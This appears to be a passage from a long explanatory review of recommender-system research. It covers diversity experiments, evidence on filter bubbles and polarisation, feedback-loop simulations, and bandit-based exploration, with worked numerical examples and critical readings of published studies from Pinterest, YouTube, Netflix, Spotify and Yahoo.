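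The engineers' explanation is that visually repetitive images bore people, so they leave sooner and are less likely to return. Facebook's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) makes a similar prediction by analogy with a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely to be drawn again. A service that follows current preferences in this way might engage people heavily at first and bore them later. This is only a theory, whereas Pinterest observed the change in behaviour. But the Pinterest post gives no group sizes or margins of error, and the company has an interest in showing that its diversity system works.

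### Tests where variety didn't reduce engagement

Variety can increase clicks even in the short term. *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2024) describes a 13-day test that the Russian search engine Yandex ran in March 2011, with about ten million queries in each group. The test group saw some fresh documents alongside the ordinary results. The share of searches with no clicks fell from 33.65% to 32.77%, and people made their first click sooner. This fits the insurance argument from the previous section, because a search engine often can't tell whether someone wants the latest news or a standard reference page.

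Other companies have reported gains in engagement and variety together:

- *CAViaR* (2023) describes a Facebook video ranking model that predicts engagement but also receives information related to diversity. Engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of people engaging with videos each day by 1.6%, and the gains grew daily.
- *Contextual Distillation Model for Diversified Recommendation* (2024) reports that watch time and variety both rose in a ten-day test on two apps from the Chinese video company Kuaishou.
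- *ConAlign* (2026) reports a longer test on Kuaishou, in which daily active users rose by 0.069%, with a margin of error running from 0.01% to 0.13%. Users also showed interest in more categories of video.

These tests are weaker evidence that variety caused the gains, because the companies changed more than variety. The Facebook model may have become better at predicting which videos people want after seeing certain others, and produced a more varied slate as a by-product. ConAlign corrected a bias in the training data that had hidden some of users' interests, and its researchers attribute the gain in retention partly to recovering those interests. But better predictions could raise both retention and variety without variety affecting retention. To isolate the effect of variety, a company would have to change only the mix of items, as Pinterest did when it removed its diversity component.

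### Spotify listeners with varied tastes

Proponents of diversity also cite a 2020 study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues. As Holtz and colleagues summarise it, listeners with more varied habits were less likely to leave the service and more likely to become paying subscribers. Listeners also chose more varied music for themselves than the algorithms played them, and those whose listening became more varied did so by relying less on the algorithms.

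These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned listeners at random to varied or narrow listening. Suppose half of listeners are music enthusiasts, of whom 80% listen widely and 5% leave each year. Among the rest, 20% listen widely and 25% leave. Even if variety has no effect on whether anyone stays, 9% of wide listeners will leave each year, compared with 21% of narrow ones, because more of the wide listeners are enthusiasts. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who plans to keep the service has more reason to explore its catalogue.

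Statistical adjustment may not solve the problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from observational methods. The observational estimates were often biased, and some were in the wrong direction, despite detailed controls and other standard techniques.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the probable narrowing of listening in their podcast experiment could eventually cause people to leave Spotify. But the evidence linking narrower listening to leaving comes from correlations reported by Anderson and colleagues, and a two-week experiment can't establish whether the narrowing would have made subscribers leave.

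### How often short tests get the direction wrong

Most people at the 2026 workshop thought that sign reversals, in which a change has opposite effects in the short and long run, are rare. They disagreed with the usual view that what looks good in a recommender in the short run often turns out to be harmful, and thought that published work overstates how common reversals are because they make a more interesting story. In a re-examination of 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have agreed with one made after two months 95% of the time. A Microsoft team could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

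Agreement at two months doesn't guarantee agreement after a year, and some agreement would occur even if the early result had no predictive value. If a company rejected nine in ten changes at each date and the two decisions were independent, they would still agree 82% of the time. Companies also tend to stop ordinary experiments that show very large effects, so these rarely become long-run tests. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

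They identify three areas where reversals are more common. One is content quality and relevance. Another is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. The third is pricing, when customers book at different times before the date they are paying for, as on Airbnb. They give four examples of reversals from changes to quality or relevance:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
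|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts for one group with fewer quality terms | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube moved "trashy" and "tabloid-style" videos down | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
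| Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | Users returned less often |

In the Facebook ranking experiment called the "minimal integrity holdout", removing the terms that penalised clickbait and pages built mainly to show adverts had the biggest effect. In the Bing example, a count of activity can mislead because people may search more when the results are poor.

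None of these changes concerned variety. Removing clickbait might leave a narrower feed that people prefer. Diversifying the YouTube homepage raised viewing from the start and the gain then grew, so the effect did not change sign. Sigerson and colleagues list it as an example of an effect changing in size. Pinterest's is the only test described here in which a short-run gain from less variety became a loss. Even at Pinterest, the effects of variety and quality may become harder to separate, because since 2025 its diversity system has also penalised lower-quality images that appear close together.

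### Whether variety recovered lost value

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that adding variety recovered some of the value recommenders had lost by optimizing for immediate feedback. YouTube's four-month test supports this for variety in a single feed, as do Pinterest's tests, though with less detail. Wang and colleagues add that the gain depends on giving people a moderate amount of variety that suits them. But the measured gains in daily users are mostly small, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Pass Culture's result is valuable partly because it is an exception to this pattern.

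The record supports a stronger claim about quality than about diversity. Several platforms accepted lower engagement in the short run to remove poor content, and gained use over the following months. Counting these cases as evidence for diversity makes the second premise look better supported than it is.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of what people value on reflection, since some users return out of habit. These companies tested whether people came back when their own recommendations became more varied. The experiments didn't isolate the effect of showing different people different things, so they provide little evidence on whether aggregate diversity is worth having.

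## Filter bubbles and feedback loops

Companies judge variety by whether people come back. The best-known public worry about recommenders concerns something else. In 2011 the activist and author Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for a state in which personalisation narrows what people see to what they already like or believe. Nguyen (2014), a researcher at GroupLens, summarises the worry as recommenders trapping people in more and more similar content and cutting them off from the variety that helps them learn. It combines four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

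1. Recommendations become narrower for each person over time.
2. They become narrower than the person's own choices would have made them.
3. Software that trains on choices it has already influenced makes the narrowing worse with each round of training.
4. The narrowing changes what people believe, or how they feel about those who disagree.

If someone follows only ten railway channels, an app that just lists the newest videos from those channels will show her only trains. Her narrow feed is therefore not evidence that software narrowed it, and it doesn't show whether her opinions have changed.

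### Narrower over time

Nguyen, Hui, Harper and colleagues looked for filter bubbles on MovieLens, GroupLens's film-rating site. They used tags describing each film's content to measure how similar two films were. For each person, they discarded the first 15 ratings, which MovieLens prompts newcomers to give, and those from the next three months, when people may rate films they saw before joining. They split the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the earliest with the latest. Both the recommendations and the films people rated became less diverse over time, though the team describes the narrowing of the recommendations as slight.

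The researchers then compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any. Those who took them narrowed less and rated films more highly. Nguyen concludes that narrowing happens naturally as people develop preferences, and that recommenders can help counteract it. But people chose for themselves whether to take recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with, so the study doesn't show that recommendations broaden anyone's taste.

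This study is weak evidence for Pariser's thesis, because the people who ignored the recommender narrowed the most. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) nevertheless cites it first to support its claim that the thesis "has held up well empirically".

How much narrowing researchers detect also depends on how detailed their categories are. Entropy over broad categories would not change if a viewer who watched five sports began watching only videos about one football club. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites a study by Sukiennik, Gao and Li in which the bubble looked stronger when the categories were more detailed. The literature review in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) makes the same point and adds that young people and men seem especially prone to narrowing within broad categories.

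A filter bubble reduces individual diversity, but aggregate diversity can rise at the same time, as seems to have happened in Spotify's podcast experiment.

### Narrower than people's own choices

The median American Facebook user in 2020 got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from politically opposed sources, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. These figures alone don't show the ranking algorithm's effect, because people choose their own friends, pages and groups, and most people's friends tend to agree with them.

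A better comparison is with an unranked feed from the same friends and pages. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. On Facebook, these users saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. The standard algorithm had therefore been showing people less of the political middle than an unranked feed would have, which supports Pariser. But the switch also increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so a feed can become more politically mixed and worse in other respects.

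The evidence on YouTube suggests that viewers' own choices do more than its recommendations to lead them to political and extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies. One tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites, not through YouTube's recommendations. Another found that viewers of extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already.

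Researchers have also used "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate viewers. In a 2024 experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, the accounts began by copying the viewing histories of real users. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. This suggests that viewers can easily leave such a bubble by watching something else, although it may persist for people who never do. However, Haroon and colleagues, who ran 100,000 such accounts, concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, although they found only a small increase in extremity from one recommendation to the next.

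Sock puppets follow a script, so they are good for isolating what the software offers to someone who behaves in a given way. They don't show how real viewers behave or how often those viewers end up in the situation the script describes.

### Training on its own recommendations

A recommender's logs record what people chose from the lists it showed them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated what happens when a recommender treats these choices as if they reflected only people's tastes.

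Their simulated community has 100 users, each with fixed tastes that determine how much every item is worth to them. The platform can't see these values. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The software ranks the available items for each user and mixes in some new ones.
2. Each user picks one item, weighing what they expect it to be worth against its place in the list. The item in position n counts for n^(−0.8) of its expected worth.
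3. The software logs the choice and retrains on everything logged so far.
4. It uses the retrained model to rank items for the next round.

An item in second place keeps 57% of its appeal and one in tenth place 16%, so a user will take the tenth item over the first only if she expects it to be worth more than six times as much. Suppose she values a jazz record at 0.5 and a folk record at 0.4, but the software, which knows little about her yet, puts the folk record first and the jazz record second. Adjusted for position, the folk record scores 0.40 and the jazz record 0.29, so she takes the folk record. The software logs her choice as evidence that she likes folk. After retraining, it ranks folk higher for her and for users who resemble her, and their choices add more folk to the log.

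Chaney and colleagues measured the result as overlap between users, dividing the number of items two people had both consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. If two people have each consumed ten items and share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared this with the overlap the same people would have had under ideal recommendations, based on their true tastes. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so only the excess counts as a distortion.

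In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, a recommender system that trained only once made users slightly too similar, but they then drifted back to the ideal level. When the system retrained every round, the excess similarity grew with each cycle for every method except random recommendation, and users got no more value in return. Among randomly paired users, recommending popular items increased similarity most, and matching items to a user's profile increased it least. Users who got less value generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. The researchers suggest that recommender systems may serve people with unusual tastes worst, because a simplified model of the community describes them badly.

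The loop also distorts testing. When researchers judge a new recommender by how well it predicts logged choices, they favour methods that resemble whichever one produced the log. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the logged data could reduce the excess overlap and raise value at the same time. Another remedy is to gather some choices that the old model didn't steer, through exploration, which the next section covers. (Whether a similar loop runs between people and language models is a question for a later section.)

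A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, and it can compare the same people under real and ideal recommendations, which no company could do. It can't show how large the effect is on an actual service, because the size depends on numbers the researchers chose, such as how steeply appeal falls with position. It can't show effects on beliefs either, because it assumes tastes never change.

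The study by Chaney and colleagues is weaker evidence for filter bubbles than people often suppose. They write that retraining pushes users towards "a more narrow range of items", but they measured how alike users became. Greater similarity between users is a loss of aggregate diversity, and it doesn't show that any one user's range shrank.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, built a simulation that follows individuals. They started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They then ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, retraining them monthly, and varied how often people took a recommended item instead of choosing for themselves, from never to always.

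On the Amazon data, demand became more concentrated on popular products as customers relied more on recommendations. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient for the whole population rose from 0.71 when nobody used recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always used them. For three of the algorithms, overlap between customers more than doubled. On the music data, overlap rose by 15% at most. The convergence that Chaney and colleagues predicted therefore depends a good deal on the product and the method.

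At the end of the two years, individual diversity was higher when people relied more on recommendations, clearly for music but only mildly for shopping. Yet it fell month by month at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain is illusory and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what each person consumes.

The results don't support that conclusion, because diversity also fell at a similar pace in the runs where nobody took any recommendations. Something other than the recommender must be driving much of the decline. Part of it may come from how the simulated people choose for themselves, since four fifths of the items they consider are already popular or ones they have consumed before. Part may come from the measure, a Gini coefficient over each person's consumption history, which tends to rise as repeats accumulate. Someone who alternates between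 a favourite artist and a new one each time scores 0 after two plays and 0.41 after twenty, without any change of habit. The pattern somewhat resembles MovieLens, where everyone's choices narrowed, but less so for those who took recommendations.

### Beliefs and feelings

Even a filter bubble created by software might not change people's opinions. After three months on a chronological feed, participants in an experiment by Guess and colleagues did not differ significantly from other users in their polarisation on issues, feelings about the two parties or political knowledge. Another experiment in the same collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed people less content from like-minded sources. This didn't change their political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess.

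Liu and colleagues, including Chaney and Stewart, tested the idea more directly by building a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. For one group, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched and two took the opposite side. For the other group, the split was three to one in favor of the same side. Participants answered questions about their views a week before watching and again immediately after.

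The slanted list changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with the balanced list, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. The experiments could reliably detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were two small shifts to the right in one experiment on the minimum wage, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

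The opening video had more influence than the recommendations. Moderates who began with a conservative video ended up with different views from those who began with a liberal one, and the estimated gaps were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of recommendations that each experiment could reliably detect. So the videos could persuade people, but changing the mix of the next few suggestions did little. Liu and colleagues also examined chains of YouTube's real recommendations and found that, contrary to the popular "rabbit hole" story, extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones.

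One field experiment did alter affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day study of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Software re-ordered each person's feed as they used it, using a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

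Only the experiment on X found an effect, possibly because of what it changed. Duration can't explain the difference, since the experiment on Facebook and Instagram ran much longer. Chronological order removed some uncivil posts on Facebook but added political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have cancelled out. On X, Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of hostile posts specifically. Their result fits the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which Twitter's ranking showed people more hostility and left them feeling worse about their opponents. Both studies concern tone, though, and neither shows that variety helps. A feed with equal numbers of insults from left and right would be politically diverse but might well make people angrier.

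### What short experiments can miss

Defenders of Pariser reply that these experiments have the wrong scale and design to detect what he feared. Liu and colleagues partly agree. Their participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and they say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, effects on a small group of vulnerable viewers, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm. In their defence, they reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some of those experiments changed opinions even on subjects where views are entrenched, such as immigration.

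This comparison shows that brief exposure can persuade, but not whether an effect builds slowly. If slanted recommendations moved someone by 0.005 a month on the scale that Liu and colleagues used, their experiments would have missed it, and a three-month trial of similar precision might too. If none of the shift faded, it would reach 0.3 after five years, nearly a third of the distance from the most liberal position to the most conservative.

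Another problem is that an experiment on individuals leaves everyone around them unchanged. Milli and colleagues point out that the trial by Guess and colleagues therefore can't capture "general equilibrium" effects, such as changes in what people post. If a ranking algorithm rewards outrage, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier posts. People on a chronological feed then read those posts too, and hear about them from friends. Because the effect reaches both groups in the experiment, comparing them doesn't measure it.

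These replies explain how researchers could have missed a real effect, but they aren't evidence that one exists. To look for slow effects, researchers could survey the political attitudes of long-term holdouts, such as the group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016. They would need to include people who had since left the platform, because the two feeds may retain different kinds of people. To look for population-wide effects, a platform would have to give different feeds to whole communities whose members mostly follow one another, for a year or more, and measure attitudes outside the app. It would need many communities, since each one counts as roughly a single observation. Until someone does this, the claim that filter bubbles have polarised whole societies remains untested by experiment. A more slanted feed does not appear to change most people's politics within a few weeks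 or months.

### Variety in news as a democratic good

Some researchers think that news should be varied whether or not readers want it or change their minds. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, argue that what counts as diverse depends on what one thinks citizens in a democracy are for. They describe four models:

- In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need. A recommender should help them pursue their own interests, and a diet of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if people freely choose it, although the software should still inform them about prominent issues, especially around elections.
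- The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in their community. Readers may see different articles, at a level of difficulty that suits each of them, but they should see the same topics.
- The deliberative model asks citizens to weigh opposing arguments, so a recommender should present several views on whatever the public is currently debating, in an impartial tone.
- The critical model aims to bring out voices that usually go unheard, including angry ones.

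Suppose a reader opens only football stories in a week when parliament is debating the minimum wage. A liberal recommender could keep showing her football. A participatory one would show her the debate, perhaps with a short explanation of what the change would mean for stadium staff. A deliberative one would add the employers' and unions' arguments, and a critical one might choose a cleaner's own account of living on the current wage. Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose five measures for these models: calibration, fragmentation, activation, representation and alternative voices. Not every measure applies to every model. They don't rank the models and leave the choice to each media company.

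This reason for diversity is separate from the argument from precedent, which depends on variety giving users something they value. Three of the four models would justify showing the football reader the wage debate even if she found it dull and used the app a little less. A fall in engagement still matters under these models, since people have to open an article to learn from it, but the standard of success is different. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. That is a failure if the goal was to reduce polarisation, but under the deliberative model the nudges achieved part of what a news recommender is supposed to do.

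## Contextual bandits and exploration budgets

A recommender that trains on its own logs learns little about the items it rarely shows. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018), a talk about Spotify's home screen, gives an example. Suppose people click on each of two items one time in ten. After ten showings each, the two items will have the same recorded click rate only 31.3% of the time, and each has a 35% chance of receiving no clicks. Software that ranks by recorded clicks would stop showing such an item and never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

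Exploration collects those data at a short-run cost. Its opposite, exploitation, means showing the option that looks best on the evidence so far.

### What a bandit learns

Statisticians study this trade-off as the "bandit" problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time. In a contextual bandit, the best machine may differ from one player to the next. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe each round as follows:

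1. The software sees a context, which is a description of the current user and the available options.
2. It chooses one option and receives a payoff, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
3. It updates its estimates using the result of that choice alone.

A contextual bandit never observes how the user would have responded to the options it didn't choose. Learning to label photographs is easier because the training data include the correct label for each photograph. A bandit that labeled a dog "cat" would learn only that "cat" received no reward.

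Regret measures how much the software loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

Regret over T rounds = expected payoff from always choosing the best option − expected payoff from the choices actually made

If the best choices would have received 50 clicks in 1,000 rounds and the software's choices received 45, its regret is 5 clicks. Exploration adds to regret at first but can reduce it later.

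### Exploration, diversity and randomness

Each of these can occur without the other two. Take the bookshop from earlier sections and its reader who mostly buys Hermann Hesse.

- Exploration alone: the shop starts stocking a little-known Hesse story collection. A fixed rule gives a slot to any book with fewer than 100 showings, so the reader sees it beside four familiar Hesse novels. Her list is as narrow as before and involves no chance, but the shop learns whether readers want the collection.
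- Diversity alone: the shop uses MMR to build a list of Hesse, historical and travel books that it has sold for years. The list is varied and always the same, and it teaches the shop almost nothing.
- Randomness alone: the shop shuffles the order of five well-known Hesse novels on every visit and keeps no record of the order.

A single design can combine variety, randomness and exploration. Pass Culture drew varied sets at random partly to help its system explore, so the fall in clicks is hard to attribute to any one of the three. For the same reason, evidence that exploration helps doesn't show that varied lists help.

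### Three algorithms

Basilico (2018), in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, explains three common algorithms with one example. Netflix has to decide which of three images to show next for the same title. Members played the title two of the four times they saw image A, one of the three times they saw B, and neither of the two times they saw C.

| Image | Plays / showings | Chance of being next, epsilon-greedy (ε = 10%) | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of being next, Thompson sampling |
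|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 4 | 93.3% | 0.15 to 0.85 | 57% |
| B | 1 / 3 | 3.3% | 0.07 to 0.81 | 31% |
| C | 0 / 2 | 3.3% | 0.01 to 0.71 | 12% |

Epsilon-greedy picks an image at random with probability ε and otherwise shows the one with the best record. It is simple, but its random picks include C as often as B, although B looks more promising, and with a fixed ε it keeps picking at random even after the best image is clear. If the recorded rates were the true ones, each random showing would lose 0.22 plays on average. At ε = 10%, a million showings would lose about 22,000 plays. Engineers can avoid this by shrinking ε over time, and Li and colleagues note that the loss per round then falls towards zero.

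An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm ranks options by how good they might plausibly be. Basilico's version starts by treating every play rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then uses the results to compute a 95% interval for each image. It shows A next because A's interval has the highest upper end, at 0.85. If the member ignores A, its interval shifts to 0.12 to 0.78, and the algorithm then shows B, whose upper end is 0.81. The algorithm therefore gives uncertain images a chance until evidence accumulates against them, without using a random draw.

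Li and colleagues designed LinUCB to do this when different people like different things. It describes a user with a list of numbers x and scores each option a:

score(a) = x·θ(a) + α × √(xᵀ A(a)⁻¹ x)

The term x·θ(a) is the predicted payoff, with weights θ(a) learned from data. The square root measures uncertainty. A(a) is a table that combines the descriptions of everyone who has seen the option, so the root is large when few similar people have seen it. The number α sets how much this uncertainty adds to the option's score.

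Suppose everyone who saw A or B likes comedies, and both members who saw C like thrillers. If these two tastes are the only features and α is 1, LinUCB gives A a score of 0.85, B 0.75 and C 1.00 for a new comedy fan. It shows C because no comedy fan has seen it. Software that ignored taste would give C a score of 0.58, the lowest of the three.

Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible rate for each image and shows the image with the highest draw. In Basilico's example, the draws are 0.38 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.18 for C, so the member sees B. The member plays the title, which gives B the same estimated distribution as A. Over many draws, each image appears in proportion to its estimated probability of being the best, which gives the percentages in the table.

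The choice between UCB and Thompson sampling depends partly on how quickly a service can update its estimates. If updates come every few hours, a UCB algorithm shows everyone in the same context the same image until the next update, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices. But Thompson sampling can show new items too often. If the software treats every click rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a new video, and people click on the current favourite 5% of the time, the new video wins 95% of the draws and gets most of the traffic until the next update, however bad it is. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that over-optimistic starting assumptions waste many impressions on a large platform and delay the discovery of good content, and argues for calibrating those assumptions to the platform's current performance.

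Despite these refinements, many production systems show random items to a fixed share of traffic. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) attributes this to engineering constraints and the fact that random exploration works with any model, including one whose uncertainty engineers can't inspect.

### What a 2% budget buys

Suppose a service makes ten million recommendations a day. People click on 5% of its normal picks and would click on 1% of random ones. If it gives 2% of impressions, or showings, to random items, the overall click rate is:

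0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 1% = 4.92%

With this exploration budget, the service loses 8,000 of the 500,000 clicks it would otherwise get each day, or 1.6%. In return, it gets 200,000 trials, or 20 for each of 10,000 new items.

Twenty showings are too few to estimate one item's click rate reliably. An item with a true click rate of 5% has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in 20 showings, while an item with a 1% rate has an 18% chance of getting at least one. Measuring a 5% rate to within a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 showings. With that many showings per item, the exploration budget would take 24 days to cover all the new items, and news articles would be worthless by then.

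Dropping weak items early leaves more of the exploration budget for the others. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 items have a 5% click rate and the rest have 1%. If the service shows each item 20 times on the first day and keeps only those with at least one click, about 2,050 remain, and each gets nearly 100 showings on the second day. But the service also discards about 180 of the 500 good items. Bandit algorithms make the same tradeoff less abruptly by giving weak-looking items fewer showings instead of none.

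Actual click rates can be far lower than in this example. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses data from a seven-day experiment at ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop, with 1,374,327 visitors and 80 items. Even the eight best items had click rates of only 0.12% to 0.53%. The researchers did not report simulations with 10,000 visitors because their bandit could not learn reliably from so few.

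Exploration also loses fewer clicks when the exploratory items are better. If people clicked on 4% of them instead of 1%, the overall click rate would be 4.98%, only 0.4% lower than without exploration. Users might not mind two random items in every hundred, but if the service spent the same budget by showing 2% of users nothing but random items, those users' click rate would fall by 80% and some would probably leave.

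### Judging a policy from logged choices

Exploration has a further use. A policy is a rule for choosing an option in a given context. If the software logs the probability with which it made each choice, engineers can estimate how a different policy would have done without showing it to anyone. The method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each logged result according to how much more or less often the new policy would have made the same choice:

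Estimated payoff per visit = (1/n) × Σ (new policy's probability / old policy's probability) × payoff

Suppose over 1,000 visits the old policy showed image A with probability 0.8 and image B with probability 0.2. A got 40 clicks from 800 showings and B got 16 from 200, so the old policy's click rate was 5.6%. A new policy would reverse the probabilities. Each click on A then counts for 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each click on B for 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The new policy's estimated click rate is (40 × 0.25 + 16 × 4) / 1,000, or 7.4%.

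Here engineers could get the same answer by averaging the clicks for each image. They need the weights when the old policy showed B mainly to people who were likely to enjoy it, because B's average would then overstate its appeal to visitors overall. Weighting each visit by the probabilities for that kind of visitor corrects this.

The method's weakness is high variance, meaning the estimate can swing widely by luck. If the old policy had shown B only 1% of the time, the log would contain about ten showings of B. To judge a policy that always shows B, engineers would give each click on B a weight of 100, so a single click would move the estimate by ten percentage points. If B's true click rate were 8%, the estimate would be 0% about 43% of the time and at least 10% otherwise. Capping the weight at 20 would make the estimate steadier but too low, averaging 1.6%. If the old policy never showed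 B, the log would have no clicks on B to weight. A small amount of deliberate exploration can therefore make the whole log more useful.

Li and colleagues used a simpler method, called replay, for logs in which the software chose uniformly at random. They stepped through the log, kept each visit where the algorithm under test would have made the logged choice, and ignored the rest. With K articles, this keeps about one visit in K, so the log must have about K times as many visits as the test needs. They prove that the results match those of a live run if visits are independent. That condition rules out readers growing bored or coming back more often because of what they saw earlier, so replay can measure clicks but not retention.

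### Yahoo, Netflix and Spotify

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. For a random subset of page views in May 2009, Yahoo chose the main article at random from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. The researchers tuned each algorithm on about 4.7 million visits from one day, then replayed about 36 million visits from the following days.

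They imagined running the algorithms on a small "learning" share of traffic, then using the resulting estimates to show everyone else the article with the highest estimated click rate. The table gives click rates for that larger group as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles. They also repeated the test with only 1% of the data available for learning.

| Algorithm | Uses reader's features | All data | 1% of data |
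|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, sharing what it learns across articles | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The paper's best-known result is that LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than plain epsilon-greedy. Most of that gain came from using information about the reader, since epsilon-greedy with the same features already got 10.8% more. Careful exploration added little when data were plentiful but much more when they were scarce. With scarce data, the version of LinUCB that shares what it learns across articles beat plain epsilon-greedy by 20.1%. These figures all come from replay, not from a live comparison of the algorithms.

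Exploration at Yahoo lost relatively few clicks because editors had already picked the pool of articles. A random article from that pool got 56% as many clicks as the best algorithm's choices, compared with 20% in the budget example above.

Netflix ran a live test of personalised artwork, which shows different members different images for the same title. A fan of Uma Thurman might see her on the artwork for *Pulp Fiction*, and a fan of John Travolta might see him. Netflix logged the chosen image, the exploration probability, the other candidates and the facts it knew at that moment, so it could evaluate new policies by replay. According to Basilico, personalised choices beat unpersonalised ones in replay, and having a varied set of images to choose from mattered. The live test also succeeded, and Netflix rolled the system out to more than 130 million members.

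The gains in live use were smaller than replay had suggested because titles compete for viewers' time, so a better image for one film may only draw viewers away from another. The images helped lesser-known titles most, which suggests that exploration can raise aggregate diversity even when it adds few total plays.

Spotify's system, Bart, had a harder problem because it had to choose both what to recommend and how to explain it. The home screen groups items into shelves, each with a reason such as recent listening, and trying every pairing of item and reason many times would take too long. Bart therefore used a model that learns from features of the listener, the item and the shelf together. It filled each shelf by using epsilon-greedy to pick candidate items one at a time, without repeats, and then ordered the shelves in the same way. McInerney and colleagues evaluated Bart on randomised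 recommendations and in a live test. The limitations they list include that the ranking does nothing to promote diversity and that maximising streams may not be the same as satisfying listeners.

### YouTube's candidate generator

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) rejected epsilon-greedy exploration for YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, calling it "not viable" because a random video from a catalogue of millions would probably be inappropriate or unwelcome. Their system, which proposes candidates for a separate ranking model, fills some places with the videos it scores highest and draws the rest at random from the next best, with higher-scoring videos more likely to be chosen.

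Serving these sampled recommendations to a small share of traffic made no significant difference to viewing time. The exploration did no obvious harm, but this test couldn't show whether it helped, because both versions still learned from the same data. To find out, the team split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, then showed sampled recommendations to one of the 5% groups and the usual ones to everyone else. The team trained one model on data from the 90% group and the 5% group with sampling, and a second on data from the 90% group and the 5% group without it. Both models had the same amount of data, but the first model's data included the results of rarer choices. Viewing time was 0.07% higher with the first model.

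The gain is small, though it is one of the cleaner measurements of what exploratory data are worth, and the data came from only 5% of users. The test lasted days and counted viewing over a horizon of hours, so it says nothing about whether users came back more often. (The next section covers a short-video study that estimated the longer-run value.)

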